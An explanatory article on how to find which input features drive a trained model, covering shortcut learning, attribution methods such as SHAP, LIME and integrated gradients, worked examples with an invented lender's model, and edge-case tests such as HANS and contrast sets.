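# Finding Which Input Features Drive a Trained Model: Single Cases, Edge Cases and Class-Level Aggregation

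## What it means for a feature to drive a model's output

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function that a computer fits to examples. In supervised learning, the most common form, developers collect inputs with their correct answers, called labels, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the function until its outputs come close to the labels. A classifier is a model that assigns each input to a category, such as "horse" or "car" for a photograph, or "approve" or "refuse" for a loan application. Many classifiers compute a score and then compare it with a threshold.

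A feature is a property of an input that can vary. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) uses the word for the separate numbers that make up an input. If a neural network predicts which intensive-care patients will die, each patient's age is one feature and each pre-existing condition is another. For photographs and text, it is more useful to also count a region of an image, a word, or any trait a person can describe, such as the length of an answer. A feature drives a model's output if the output depends on it. Finding such features is part of the field known as explainable AI or interpretable machine learning. It matters because a model can give right answers for reasons that nobody intended and that hold only in the data at hand.

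### What test accuracy leaves open

Developers usually judge a classifier by its test accuracy, the share of correct answers on examples held back from training. These examples are normally split off at random from the same pool as the training examples, so they contain the same regularities. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the consequence with a small neural network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than guessing once position no longer matched category, because it had learned to classify by location. A rule based on shape would have passed the original test just as well, as would one that counted white pixels, since the moons were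 smaller, so no test on pictures from the same source could have distinguished the three rules.

Real datasets have the same weakness. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) point out that test sets often share the misleading correlations of the training data, so accuracy stays high until deployment. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues found that a classifier with excellent test accuracy recognised horse photographs mainly by a source tag in the corner.

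Accuracy can also be uninformative when the data are sound. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained models repeatedly on the same data and changed only arbitrary choices, such as the random seed that sets the starting numbers. The models were equally accurate on held-back data but behaved differently on stress tests, which are inputs designed to probe one particular behaviour. This happened in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. Many different functions can reach the same accuracy, and which of them training produces is more or less accidental. An auditor therefore has to examine the particular model that will go into use, because its training data, design and accuracy together do not determine which features it depends on.

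A score can mislead because a model can do well without the evidence it is supposed to weigh. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) tested eight systems on 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. A medical language model that received only the text of the question scored 55.3%, higher than two systems that also received the X-ray. It scored 91.8% on a block of 452 questions about findings that were all present, but answering Yes every time would have scored 100% on that block.

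This kind of success is usually called the Clever Hans effect. Hans was a horse exhibited in Germany in the early 1900s that seemed to read and do sums, tapping out answers with a hoof. In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst reported that the horse tapped numbers written on cards correctly in 98% of tests when the questioner knew the answer, but in 8% when nobody present did. He traced the difference to a slight upward jerk of the head that questioners unintentionally made when the taps reached the right number.

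The head movement was a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the available data but has no proper connection to the task. Geirhos and colleagues instead use the word for a decision rule that does well on test data from the same source as the training data but fails on data from other sources. Steinmann and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, call the link between the feature and the label a spurious correlation, and speak of a shortcut only once a model bases its decisions on it. Treating the shortcut as a feature is useful because one can then ask separately whether a given model relies on it.

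Steinmann and colleagues also distinguish two sources of misleading links. Some links exist in the world, such as waterbirds appearing against water more often than landbirds do. Others come from how the data was gathered, as when every waterbird picture in a collection happens to carry one photographer's signature. Gathering more data more carefully may remove the link to the signature, but it won't remove the link to water.

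### Association, reliance and acceptability

People who ask whether a feature "matters" may be asking any of three questions, and answering one does not answer the others. The first is whether the feature is statistically associated with the label in the data. The second is whether the model relies on the feature, meaning that the model's output changes when the feature changes. The third is whether any such reliance is acceptable for the task.

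A feature can be associated with the correct answer in the data before anyone trains a model, so association doesn't show that a particular model relies on the feature. The direct way to establish reliance is to change the feature and see whether the output changes. Pfungst did this by putting blinders on the horse Hans, who got 89% of answers right when he could see the questioner and 6% when he could not. Lotfinia and colleagues kept each question fixed and substituted another patient's X-ray, for which the opposite answer was correct. Four systems changed roughly half of the answers they had first got right, while LLaVA-Med-7B changed none because it answered Yes to everything. Mistral-Small-4-119B is harder to classify. It changed 15.0% of its correct answers when the correct answer for the new X-ray was the opposite, and 13.6% when it was the same. Its output depended slightly on the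 image, but apparently not on anything in the image relevant to the question.

A model can ignore a feature that is associated with the label. The shapes of the stars and moons predicted the category perfectly, but the network used location instead.

The reverse case is harder to accept at first. Haufe and colleagues describe a disease that is linked to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a good model may correct each reading for the patient's age, and its output then depends on a feature that has no association with the disease at all. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. The smallest version needs only two features. Let *Y* be the label, let *X*₂ be unrelated to it, and let *X*₁ = *Y* − *X*₂. The best linear model adds the two features, and the unwanted part cancels:

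*X*₁ + *X*₂ = (*Y* − *X*₂) + *X*₂ = *Y*

If the label is 1 and *X*₂ is 3, then *X*₁ is −2 and the sum is 1, as it should be.

Whether this model relies on *X*₂ depends on what happens to *X*₁ when *X*₂ changes. If *X*₂ rises by one and *X*₁ stays fixed, the output rises by one. But in the process that produces the data, a rise in *X*₂ lowers *X*₁ by the same amount, so the output doesn't change. Haufe and colleagues use such examples to question the whole notion of a model "using" a feature. It seems enough to draw the milder conclusion that a claim of reliance is incomplete unless it specifies what stays fixed while the feature changes.

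Confusing association with reliance is common in published research. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 181 business studies that used either of two popular explanation tools, one of which produces SHAP values (scores for each feature's share in a prediction). About 42.5% of the studies treated an explanation of the model as evidence about the world, for instance about which smartphone features customers prefer. This inference is unsafe because two models with nearly the same accuracy can yield markedly different explanations, which can't both be right about what customers prefer.

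Neither property shows that the feature causes the outcome being predicted. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl, 2020) gives the example of a model that predicts tomorrow's weather from wet ground. Wet ground is informative because today's rain caused it, but hosing down the street will not bring rain tomorrow. Relying on wet ground may still be acceptable in a forecast.

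Whether it is acceptable for a model to rely on a feature depends on the task, and cannot be read from the data or the model alone. Steinmann and colleagues give the example of classifying birds. If the task is to classify them by bodily characteristics, the background is a shortcut, but if the task is to classify them by habitat, the background is the relevant feature and the bird's appearance is a distraction. What is acceptable can even change between questions in the same test. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MedQA-MM*, audited multiple-choice medical questions that come with images, and they do not rule out any kind of cue in general. A chest tube may give away the diagnosis in one image and be what the question asks about in another. Some cues, though, cannot be justified this way. In 306 of the questions, the correct option was conspicuously longer or more specific than the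 wrong ones, and average accuracy fell by 6.58 percentage points when the researchers rewrote the options to remove that difference. The drop establishes reliance on the cue, but we have to consider the purpose of a medical examination to judge that reliance unacceptable.

### A lender's model

An invented example, small enough to work through by hand, keeps these distinctions concrete. A lender's model takes three facts from each loan application: whether the applicant has a high income (*I*), applied online (*T*), and is a first-time borrower (*G*). Each is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and all eight combinations are equally common. The model computes

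score = 4*I* + 2*T*(2*G* − 1)

and approves the application if the score is 3 or more. The bracket equals +1 for a first-time borrower and −1 for anyone else. Applying online therefore adds 2 points for first-time borrowers and takes 2 points away from repeat borrowers, while for people who do not apply online the last term vanishes and borrowing history makes no difference.

| High income (*I*) | Applied online (*T*) | First-time borrower (*G*) | Score | Decision |
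|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | refuse |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −2 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | refuse |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | approve |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | approve |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | refuse |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 | approve |

The model approves three combinations, all with high income. It refuses the fourth high-income combination, the repeat borrower who applies online (*I* = 1, *T* = 1, *G* = 0), with a score of 2. If the same person had applied by another route, the score would have been 4 and the model would have approved the loan. So the model relies on the application route. Because the eight combinations are equally common, no feature predicts another, and the ambiguity of the blood-pressure case does not arise. The table doesn't record who repaid, so it can't show whether any feature is associated with the label. Whether a lender should treat customers differently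 for applying online is for the lender, and perhaps a regulator, to decide.

### One input, a group, the whole model

An explanation can also be local or global. A local explanation concerns one prediction, such as why the model rejected a particular applicant. A global explanation concerns the whole model, which in practice usually means its average behaviour over some dataset, as Molnar and colleagues define it. In the intensive-care example of Haufe and colleagues, a global method gives age a single importance score, while a local method gives it a separate score for each patient.

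An explanation can also cover a group of inputs, a scope between local and global. The group may be a class, meaning all inputs of one category, such as every approved application, or a cohort, meaning a subgroup specified in advance or found by a clustering algorithm. *ReasonX* (2026) describes the groups in this line of research as similar cases with the same prediction and similar explanations. There is no settled convention for classifying group explanations as local or global. *Interpretability of machine learning based prediction models in healthcare* (2020) notes that they can be considered global, if the subgroup is treated as a population of its own, or local, if the explanations of its members are collected. *Scope of Interpretability*, a section of Christoph Molnar's online textbook, presents the same two approaches as practical procedures.

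A feature's effect depends on the scope of the question. Applying online led the lender's model to refuse the repeat borrower, but it adds 2 points for first-time borrowers as a group. So there is no single yes-or-no answer to whether applying online helps in the model as a whole.

### Three senses of "edge case"

Engineers use "edge case" for an extreme situation that a system has to handle, such as February 29 for a booking system. In work on trained models, the term has at least three meanings.

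An input may be an edge case because it is rare. Geirhos and colleagues cite image classifiers that fail to recognise a cow on a beach. Most photographs of cows show them on grass, so a model that detects grass instead of cows loses very little average accuracy, and its errors occur mostly in the few pictures that show one without the other.

An input may instead lie close to the decision boundary, where the output switches from one category to another. A small change in a feature can reverse the decision there, so these inputs help show which features determine the decision. They need not be unusual in any other way. In the lender's example, none of the eight combinations is rare, but four of them score 2 or 4, one point below or above the threshold.

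Finally, a researcher may build inputs that separate features which normally occur together, for example by pasting a landbird onto a lake or placing a star where only moons have appeared. The simplest form is a counterfactual pair, two inputs that differ in only one feature as far as possible, such as the refused applicant and the same applicant using another route. Building inputs this way gives the most direct evidence that a model relies on a feature, but Molnar and colleagues warn that artificial combinations can fall outside anything the data would produce. The model was never trained on such inputs and may never receive them in use, so its response to them can mislead.

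Several kinds of evidence bear on how well people can find the features that drive a model, and each can establish different things. Case reports describe shortcuts that someone found in a working model. They prove that shortcuts can be found, but not how many were missed. Mathematical proofs cover every model that meets their assumptions, but a given model may not meet them. When researchers plant a cue in the training data, they know the right answer in advance and can check an explanation against it, though a planted cue may be easier to find than a natural one. User studies measure whether people draw correct conclusions from an explanation, which they may not, even when the explanation is accurate. Automated audits use software to do the search, and researchers have applied them to language models and to reward models, which score other models' answers during training.

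## Explaining a single prediction

Most methods for explaining one prediction produce an attribution, a set of scores for how much each feature contributed to the output. In an additive attribution, the scores and a starting value add up exactly or approximately to the output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) sorts such methods by five choices: what it means for a feature to be absent, which reference input to compare with, which path to follow from the reference to the actual input, which altered copies of the input to test, and how to pass credit back through a network. Every method makes at least one of these choices, and different choices can produce different scores for the same prediction from the same model.

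### Gradients and integrated gradients

The gradient of a model at a given input is a list of slopes, one per feature. Each slope is the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Gradients are quick to compute for neural networks, but a slope is a poor measure of how much a feature contributed to the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives an example with a single feature *x*. The output rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At *x* = 2 the slope is zero, so the gradient attributes none of the output to *x*, although the output would have been 0 if *x* had been 0.

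Their remedy, integrated gradients, needs a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. The calculation follows a straight line from the baseline *x*′ to the input *x*, averages the slope along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance that the feature has moved:

IG*ᵢ* = (*xᵢ* − *x*′*ᵢ*) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*/∂*xᵢ* (*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′)) dα

In the example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half. The average slope is 0.5, so the score is 0.5 × 2 = 1, which is the whole change in the output. The scores always sum to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline, a property called completeness. Software approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient calculations.

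Multiplying by the distance from the baseline gives every black pixel a score of zero when the baseline is black, even if the model recognises an object by its dark parts. Sarpong and Commey consider an all-zero baseline almost always wrong for images and recommend a blurred or average image instead.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

A neural network computes its output in layers of simple units. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the output score and passes it back one layer at a time. Each unit divides its share, called relevance, among the units that feed into it, in proportion to what each one contributed:

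*Rᵢ* = Σ*ⱼ* (*zᵢⱼ* / Σ*ₖ* *zₖⱼ*) *Rⱼ*

Here *zᵢⱼ* is the contribution of unit *i* to unit *j*. If a unit has 6 points of relevance and received contributions of 1 and 2 from two units, it passes 2 points back to the first and 4 to the second. Each layer passes back exactly as much relevance as it received, so the scores of the input features sum to the output.

The basic rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. For example, contributions of 3 and −2.9 split the same 6 points into 180 and −174. Developers therefore add a small constant to the denominator or use different rules in different layers. Even when the scores add up to the correct total, Sarpong and Commey point out that some rules can assign relevance to a feature with no effect on the output. Sundararajan and colleagues object that two networks that compute the same function can get different scores, because the method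 depends on each network's internal structure. This is a defect when the goal is to find which features the output depends on, since those features are the same for both networks.

### LIME's local linear fit

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which works on any model that a user can run. It first divides the input into parts that people can recognise, such as words or patches of an image. It then makes thousands of copies with randomly chosen parts removed, runs the model on each copy, and gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original. Finally it fits a simple linear model *g* to the outputs of the real model *f*, by minimising

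Σ*_z* π(*z*) [*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*)]² + Ω(*g*)

where π(*z*) is the closeness of copy *z* to the original and Ω penalises complicated explanations. The coefficients of *g* are the scores.

Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction by a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. The words that most influenced the prediction included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. The model could have picked this up from the training data, where "Posting" occurred in 22% of the examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

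A LIME user has to choose how large a neighbourhood to fit, and this choice can change a feature's score a lot even when each fit is correct. For the refused applicant from the lender's example (*I* = 1, *T* = 1, *G* = 0), applying online gets a score of −2 if nearly all the weight goes to applications that differ from this one in at most one feature. If all eight combinations have equal weight, it gets 0, because the penalty for repeat borrowers cancels the bonus for first-time borrowers.

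### SHAP values

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, adapted a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Imagine revealing the features of an input one at a time. Each time, the expected output changes, and the newly revealed feature gets credit for the change. Since the credit depends on the order, the SHAP value of a feature is its average credit over all possible orders:

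φ*ᵢ* = Σ*_S* [ |*S*|! (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! / *d*! ] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)]

The sum is over every set *S* of features that excludes feature *i*. Here *d* is the number of features, and *v*(*S*) is the expected output when only the features in *S* are known. The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in *S* come before *i* in a random ordering of the features.

Lundberg and Lee proved that only these scores satisfy three reasonable conditions at once, including the condition that they add up to the output. The proof takes *v* as given, however, so it doesn't settle how to compute an output when some features are missing. There are two main ways to do it. With marginal sampling, one keeps the known values and draws the others from their overall distribution in the data, whatever the known values are:

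*v*(*S*) = E[*f*(*x_S*, *X*_rest)]

With conditional sampling, one draws the others only from inputs that share the known values:

*v*(*S*) = E[*f*(*X*) | *X_S* = *x_S*]

Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values by the conditional formula, but simplify the calculation by assuming that features are independent, which reduces the formula to the marginal one. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) says that the marginal version is more widely used because conditional distributions are hard to sample from.

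The refused application is small enough to work through with marginal sampling. The average score over all eight combinations is 2, and this is the starting value. Revealing the high income raises the expected score by 2 in every order, so income gets +2. Revealing that the applicant applied online changes nothing if the borrowing history is still unknown, since the bonus and the penalty are equally likely. If the applicant is already known to be a repeat borrower, it lowers the expected score by 1, from an even chance of the 2-point penalty to certainty. Each order is equally common, so applying online gets −0.5. Revealing that the applicant is not a first-time borrower lowers the expected score by 1 if it comes before the application route and by 2 if it comes after, so this feature gets −1.5. The starting value and the three SHAP values add up to the actual score:

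2 + 2 − 0.5 − 1.5 = 2

The features in this example are independent, so conditional sampling would give the same values. Suppose the lender also records home ownership, the model ignores it, and the homeowners are exactly the high-income applicants. With marginal sampling, income still gets +2 and home ownership gets 0. With conditional sampling, they get +1 each, because knowing whether someone owns a home is as informative as knowing their income.

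Sarpong and Commey describe a disagreement among researchers over which version to use. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend marginal sampling for almost every purpose. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer conditional sampling for managing risk, because marginal sampling can test the model on inputs that could not occur, such as a low-income homeowner in this file. Marginal sampling seems better for finding out what a model relies on, since it gives no credit to a column the model doesn't use.

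Calculating Shapley values exactly requires evaluating every subset of features, and 20 features have more than a million subsets. Kernel SHAP therefore samples subsets and estimates the values with a weighted linear fit much like LIME's. TreeSHAP calculates them exactly, but only for models built from decision trees.

### Anchors

An anchor is an if-then rule that holds a prediction fixed. Its conditions come from the input, and the prediction stays the same with high probability whenever the conditions hold, however the other features vary. In symbols, if *A* is the rule and δ is the tolerated share of exceptions,

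P( *f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) | *A* holds for *x*′ ) ≥ 1 − δ

For the refused applicant, "if a repeat borrower applies online, refuse" is an anchor without exceptions, because the model refuses such applicants at either income. Neither condition is sufficient alone, because the model refuses only three of the four online combinations and three of the four repeat-borrower combinations.

The anchor leaves out income, although income has the largest SHAP value. The two results are compatible because the high income pushed the score towards approval, but not far enough. The anchor shows what made the refusal certain, while the SHAP values show how the score came about. An anchor also has an explicit scope, here a quarter of all combinations, which a list of SHAP values lacks.

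### How the baseline changes the answer

Marginal SHAP values compare an input with the whole dataset. Another option is to compare it with a single baseline, replacing each missing feature with the baseline's value. The refused application's scores then vary considerably with the baseline.

| Compared with | Starting score | High income | Applied online | Not a first-time borrower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
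| All eight combinations | 2 | +2 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Low income, other route, repeat borrower | 0 | +4 | −2 | 0 |
| High income, other route, repeat borrower | 4 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| High income, other route, first-time borrower | 4 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| High income, online, first-time borrower | 6 | 0 | 0 | −4 |

Every row adds up to 2 and is correct for its own comparison. A feature that has the same value in the input and the baseline always scores 0. In the last three rows the baseline is an application that the model approved, so each row is a reasonable answer to "why was I refused when that person was not?" Yet the route accounts for the refusal in one row, and borrowing history does in the other two. A lender could easily pick the baseline that gives the most comfortable explanation.

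In the fourth row, applying online adds 2 points if it changes before the borrowing history does and subtracts 2 points if it changes afterwards. The two effects cancel, so it scores 0. A score of 0 therefore doesn't show that the model ignores a feature, even for the one input being explained.

### Why methods disagree

Two methods can also disagree when they use the same baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model that outputs the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients give all the credit to the first number, because it is the smaller one all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values, the game-theory rule behind SHAP, give each number half, because the output stays at 0 until both have changed. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either result is somewhat subjective.

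*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) traces such disagreements to dependence between features in the data, as with income and home ownership, and to interaction in the model, where the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. In the lender's model, application route interacts with borrowing history. For the refused applicant, revealing the route first leaves the expected score unchanged, revealing it last lowers it by 1, and the SHAP value is the average, −0.5. If the comparison includes only repeat borrowers, the interaction disappears and all three measures equal −1.

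*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) measured how often explanations of the same prediction disagree in practice. Of the 25 data scientists interviewed, 21 said they had often run into such disagreements. The study then compared six explanation methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on seven-feature records of criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negatively correlated feature rankings for some defendants, so features near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. On news text, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words.

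Some of these conflicts arise because the methods measure different things. Plain gradients agreed closely with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and integrated gradients agreed closely with gradients multiplied by the feature's value. Methods from different pairs disagreed strongly, as expected, since the first pair measures slopes and the second multiplies slopes by feature values. Agreement also depends on the unit being scored. On images, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when both scored the same patches, but the correlation was 0.001 for integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels.

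Measurements from 2026 show the same problem, and also that a single method can give different results when run again on the same inputs. For a credit-risk model in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features over the whole dataset, but LIME's first feature was SHAP's eleventh. *XALIGN* (2026) reports that TreeSHAP, Kernel SHAP and LIME sometimes differ even on whether a feature raises or lowers the output. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) ran Kernel SHAP five times on the same inputs with different random seeds. On one large dataset, even the top feature often changed between runs, and using more background data did not reliably help. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) grouped numerical features into bins. With three bins, SHAP values typically shifted by about 5% of the total attribution, although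 the predictions hardly changed. This was enough to reorder features in the middle of the ranking but not at the top. With five or more bins, LIME's scores shifted no more than they did between repeated runs of LIME. It therefore makes sense to run each method several times before comparing two of them.

Sarpong and Commey argue that a disagreement is informative about the model only if both methods make the same choices about baselines, missing features and so on. This is slightly too strong, because many of those choices stop mattering if a model has no interactions and its features are independent. A disagreement can therefore be a sign that the model isn't so simple near that input, even when the methods' choices differ.

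Agreement between methods is harder to interpret. *XALIGN* treats it as a reason for confidence, but *AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) calls this circular, since methods can agree and all be wrong. Katakam trained neural networks on synthetic data with 20 features, of which only five or six determined the label. When the label depended on a weighted sum of features, SHAP gave 16% of its attribution to irrelevant features and LIME gave 17%. When it depended on interactions, the shares rose to 50% and 63%. Some of this attribution may not be error, because the networks had fitted every training example, including ones with randomly wrong labels, and may have used irrelevant features to do it. Still, the large difference between the tasks suggests that attributions are less trustworthy when features interact.

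### Which cases to inspect

Nobody can read an explanation for every input, so developers have to choose some, and the choice affects what they find.

Many people start with confident errors, which are inputs where the model gave a wrong answer a high probability. These help to find features that cause mistakes, but they can't reveal a shortcut that works throughout the test data, because such a shortcut causes no errors there. A model may also use different features when it is wrong, which is why Katakam excluded errors when scoring the methods. Confidence is also a weak filter, since Katakam's networks were on average about 94% confident when wrong and 99% when right.

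Minor features look more important in borderline cases than they usually are, because almost any feature can change the decision when the score is close to the threshold. *XALIGN* also lists complicated decision boundaries as a place where explanation methods are likely to disagree, so explanations of borderline cases may be less reliable than others.

Random draws represent typical behaviour well but easily miss rare behaviour. If a feature matters for 1% of inputs, 50 random cases will contain no example of it about 60% of the time. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore proposed a procedure that chooses a few cases whose explanations together cover as many important features as possible. In simulations, it worked better than random choice for identifying which of two models would perform better on new data, especially when only a few cases were shown. Because the procedure relies on the explanations,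 it can't correct for important features missing from them.

### What one case can establish

A single case can prove that a model relies on a feature, provided that someone checks the explanation by changing that feature. Here, changing the applicant's route turns the refusal into an approval. The SHAP value of −0.5 could not have replaced this test. Changing the route changes the output by 2 points, although people often read a SHAP value as the size of that change.

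The result doesn't carry over to other applicants. A low-income repeat borrower who applies online has the same SHAP value of −0.5 for the route, but switching to another route only raises the score from −2 to 0, which is still a refusal. For a high-income first-time borrower who applies online, the value is +0.5, and switching would lower the score from 6 to 4, which is still an approval. In the lender's model, the route changes the decision only for repeat borrowers with a high income, and studying the one refused applicant wouldn't show how many other applicants are in that position. The result doesn't carry over to other models either. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compares models that make the same predictions and finds that their SHAP values can still differ.

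## Testing a model with edge cases

A tester can change one feature of an input, run the model again, and compare the result with the original output as a control. Any systematic difference comes from the edit, because everything else stayed the same. A tester can repeat this on hundreds of inputs but often learns little from ordinary ones, because the features in question nearly always occur together. Edge cases are inputs where those features occur separately, and a tester can look for them in existing data or build them.

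### Finding edge cases in existing data

The model's errors on labelled data are the easiest cases to collect. If many errors share a property, such as an unusual background, the tester can check whether that property causes them. Errors can't reveal a shortcut that gives the right answer throughout the data.

Low-margin inputs are nearly as easy to find. The margin is the distance between the score and the threshold or, with several categories, between the two highest scores. For each low-margin input, one can look up the nearest unlike neighbour, the most similar real input with a different prediction. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023) also describes the semi-factual, the most distant input with the same prediction. The applicant whom the lender's model refused (*I* = 1, *T* = 1, *G* = 0) has two nearest unlike neighbours. One differs only in using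 another route, and the other only in being a first-time borrower. The semi-factual is a low-income first-time borrower who used another route, whom the model also refuses although all three features differ.

Neither approach looks for inputs that are merely rare. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!*, proposed a method that first selects prototypes, typical examples that together resemble the whole dataset, and then criticisms, examples that the prototypes represent badly. It measures resemblance by the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which is small when two sets of points have similar distributions. The calculation needs a function *k* that scores how similar two inputs are, for instance from 0 for very different to 1 for identical. For *n* inputs *x* and *m* prototypes *z*,

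MMD² = (1/*n*²) Σ*ᵢⱼ* *k*(*xᵢ*, *xⱼ*) − (2/*nm*) Σ*ᵢⱼ* *k*(*xᵢ*, *zⱼ*) + (1/*m*²) Σ*ᵢⱼ* *k*(*zᵢ*, *zⱼ*)

MMD² adds the average similarity among the inputs to the average similarity among the prototypes, then subtracts twice the average similarity between inputs and prototypes. It is lowest when the prototypes are close to many inputs but not to each other. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) describes a search that starts with no prototypes and repeatedly adds the input that lowers MMD² the most.

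For example, a set of ten cow photographs might have nine taken on grass and one on a beach. If the similarity is 1 within each group and 0 between the groups, the average similarity among the inputs is 0.82. MMD² is 0.82 − 1.8 + 1 = 0.02 with one grass photograph as the prototype and 0.82 − 0.2 + 1 = 1.62 with the beach photograph, so the method picks a grass photograph.

To find criticisms, one subtracts an input's average similarity to the prototypes from its average similarity to all the data. The beach photograph gets 0.1 − 0 = 0.1, and each grass photograph gets 0.9 − 1 = −0.1. Jitkrittum (2017), in a talk with the same title as the paper, explains that the original method takes large values of either sign and adds a term that favours variety. The photographs tie here because their values are the same size. *Case-based Explainability for Random Forest* (Yampolsky, Desai and colleagues,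 2024) takes only the highest values, which would select the beach photograph.

Criticisms normally describe the dataset, not the model. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) reports that the criticisms for a collection of small photographs included aeroplanes on white backgrounds, and concludes that sky is important for the aeroplane class. This is good evidence that aeroplanes and sky are associated in the data, and a good reason to test a model on aeroplanes without sky, but it doesn't show that any model relies on sky. Yampolsky and colleagues' method reflects the model more directly because it takes the similarity scores from the model. Their models consist of many decision trees, and two inputs count as similar if the trees often sort them into the same final group.

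### HANS and the word-overlap shortcut

Existing data may contain too few edge cases to settle a question. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) studied natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another. They suspected that models answered "yes" whenever all the words of the second sentence appeared in the first. In MNLI, a training set of 392,702 sentence pairs, they found 2,158 pairs where this shortcut gives the right answer and only 261 where it gives the wrong one. In 133 of those 261, the first sentence contained a negation that the second lacked, so a model could get them right with a different shortcut.

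The HANS test set contains 30,000 sentence pairs built from 30 templates. In every pair, the first sentence contains all the words of the second. The first sentence implies the second in only half of the pairs. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" doesn't imply "The doctor paid the actor". Separate templates test for two narrower shortcuts, in which a model treats any unbroken run of words from the first sentence, or any complete clause in it, as implied.

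BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, scored 84% on ordinary MNLI test pairs. On HANS, it scored 95% to 99% where the implication held, but 16%, 4% and 16% on the three groups of templates where it didn't. Random guessing would have scored 50%. Three other models scored between 1% and 11% on those three groups.

The sentences are somewhat awkward, and online workers got only 76% right. But they did equally well whether or not the implication held, so difficulty alone can't explain the models' lopsided result. McCoy and colleagues also retrained the models with about 30,000 similar pairs added to MNLI, and BERT then scored 100%. The original training data had contained too few counterexamples for BERT to drop the shortcut. When the added pairs included passive sentences only where the implication failed, BERT got every passive sentence wrong where the implication held, apparently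 because it had replaced one shortcut with another.

HANS varies the right answer while keeping the overlap complete. Varying the overlap instead would test reliance directly. Naik and colleagues did this in an earlier experiment, cited by McCoy and colleagues, by appending "and true is true" to the second sentence, which reduces the overlap without changing the right answer. Their experiment also gave evidence of the shortcut, so the two together make a stronger case than either alone.

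### Contrast sets

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) builds contrast sets by having experts make small edits to real test items, usually changing the right answer. For example, changing "We ate spaghetti with forks" to "We ate spaghetti with meatballs" makes the last two words describe the spaghetti instead of the eating. The edit leaves most of the item's incidental features unchanged, so a model that relies on them will keep its old answer, which is now wrong.

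The experts, in most cases the people who had created the datasets, covered ten datasets. An edit typically took one to three minutes. They worked without looking at any model's answers, so that the test would not be tailored to the quirks of one model. Models that were among the best of their time scored as follows on five of the datasets, in percent:

| Task (dataset) | Original test | Edited items | All items in a set correct |
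|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| Sentences about two images (NLVR2) | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| Numerical questions about a text (DROP) | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Sentence structure (UD English) | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

The values in the last column, which Gardner and colleagues call contrast consistency, are low partly because a model must get every item in a set right. A model that gets 80% of items right, with unrelated errors, will get all three items in a set right only 51% of the time. The result for sentence structure is more revealing because, counting each pair of sentences once, the parser got exactly one of the two right in about 76% of pairs, as expected if it usually assigned the same structure before and after the edit.

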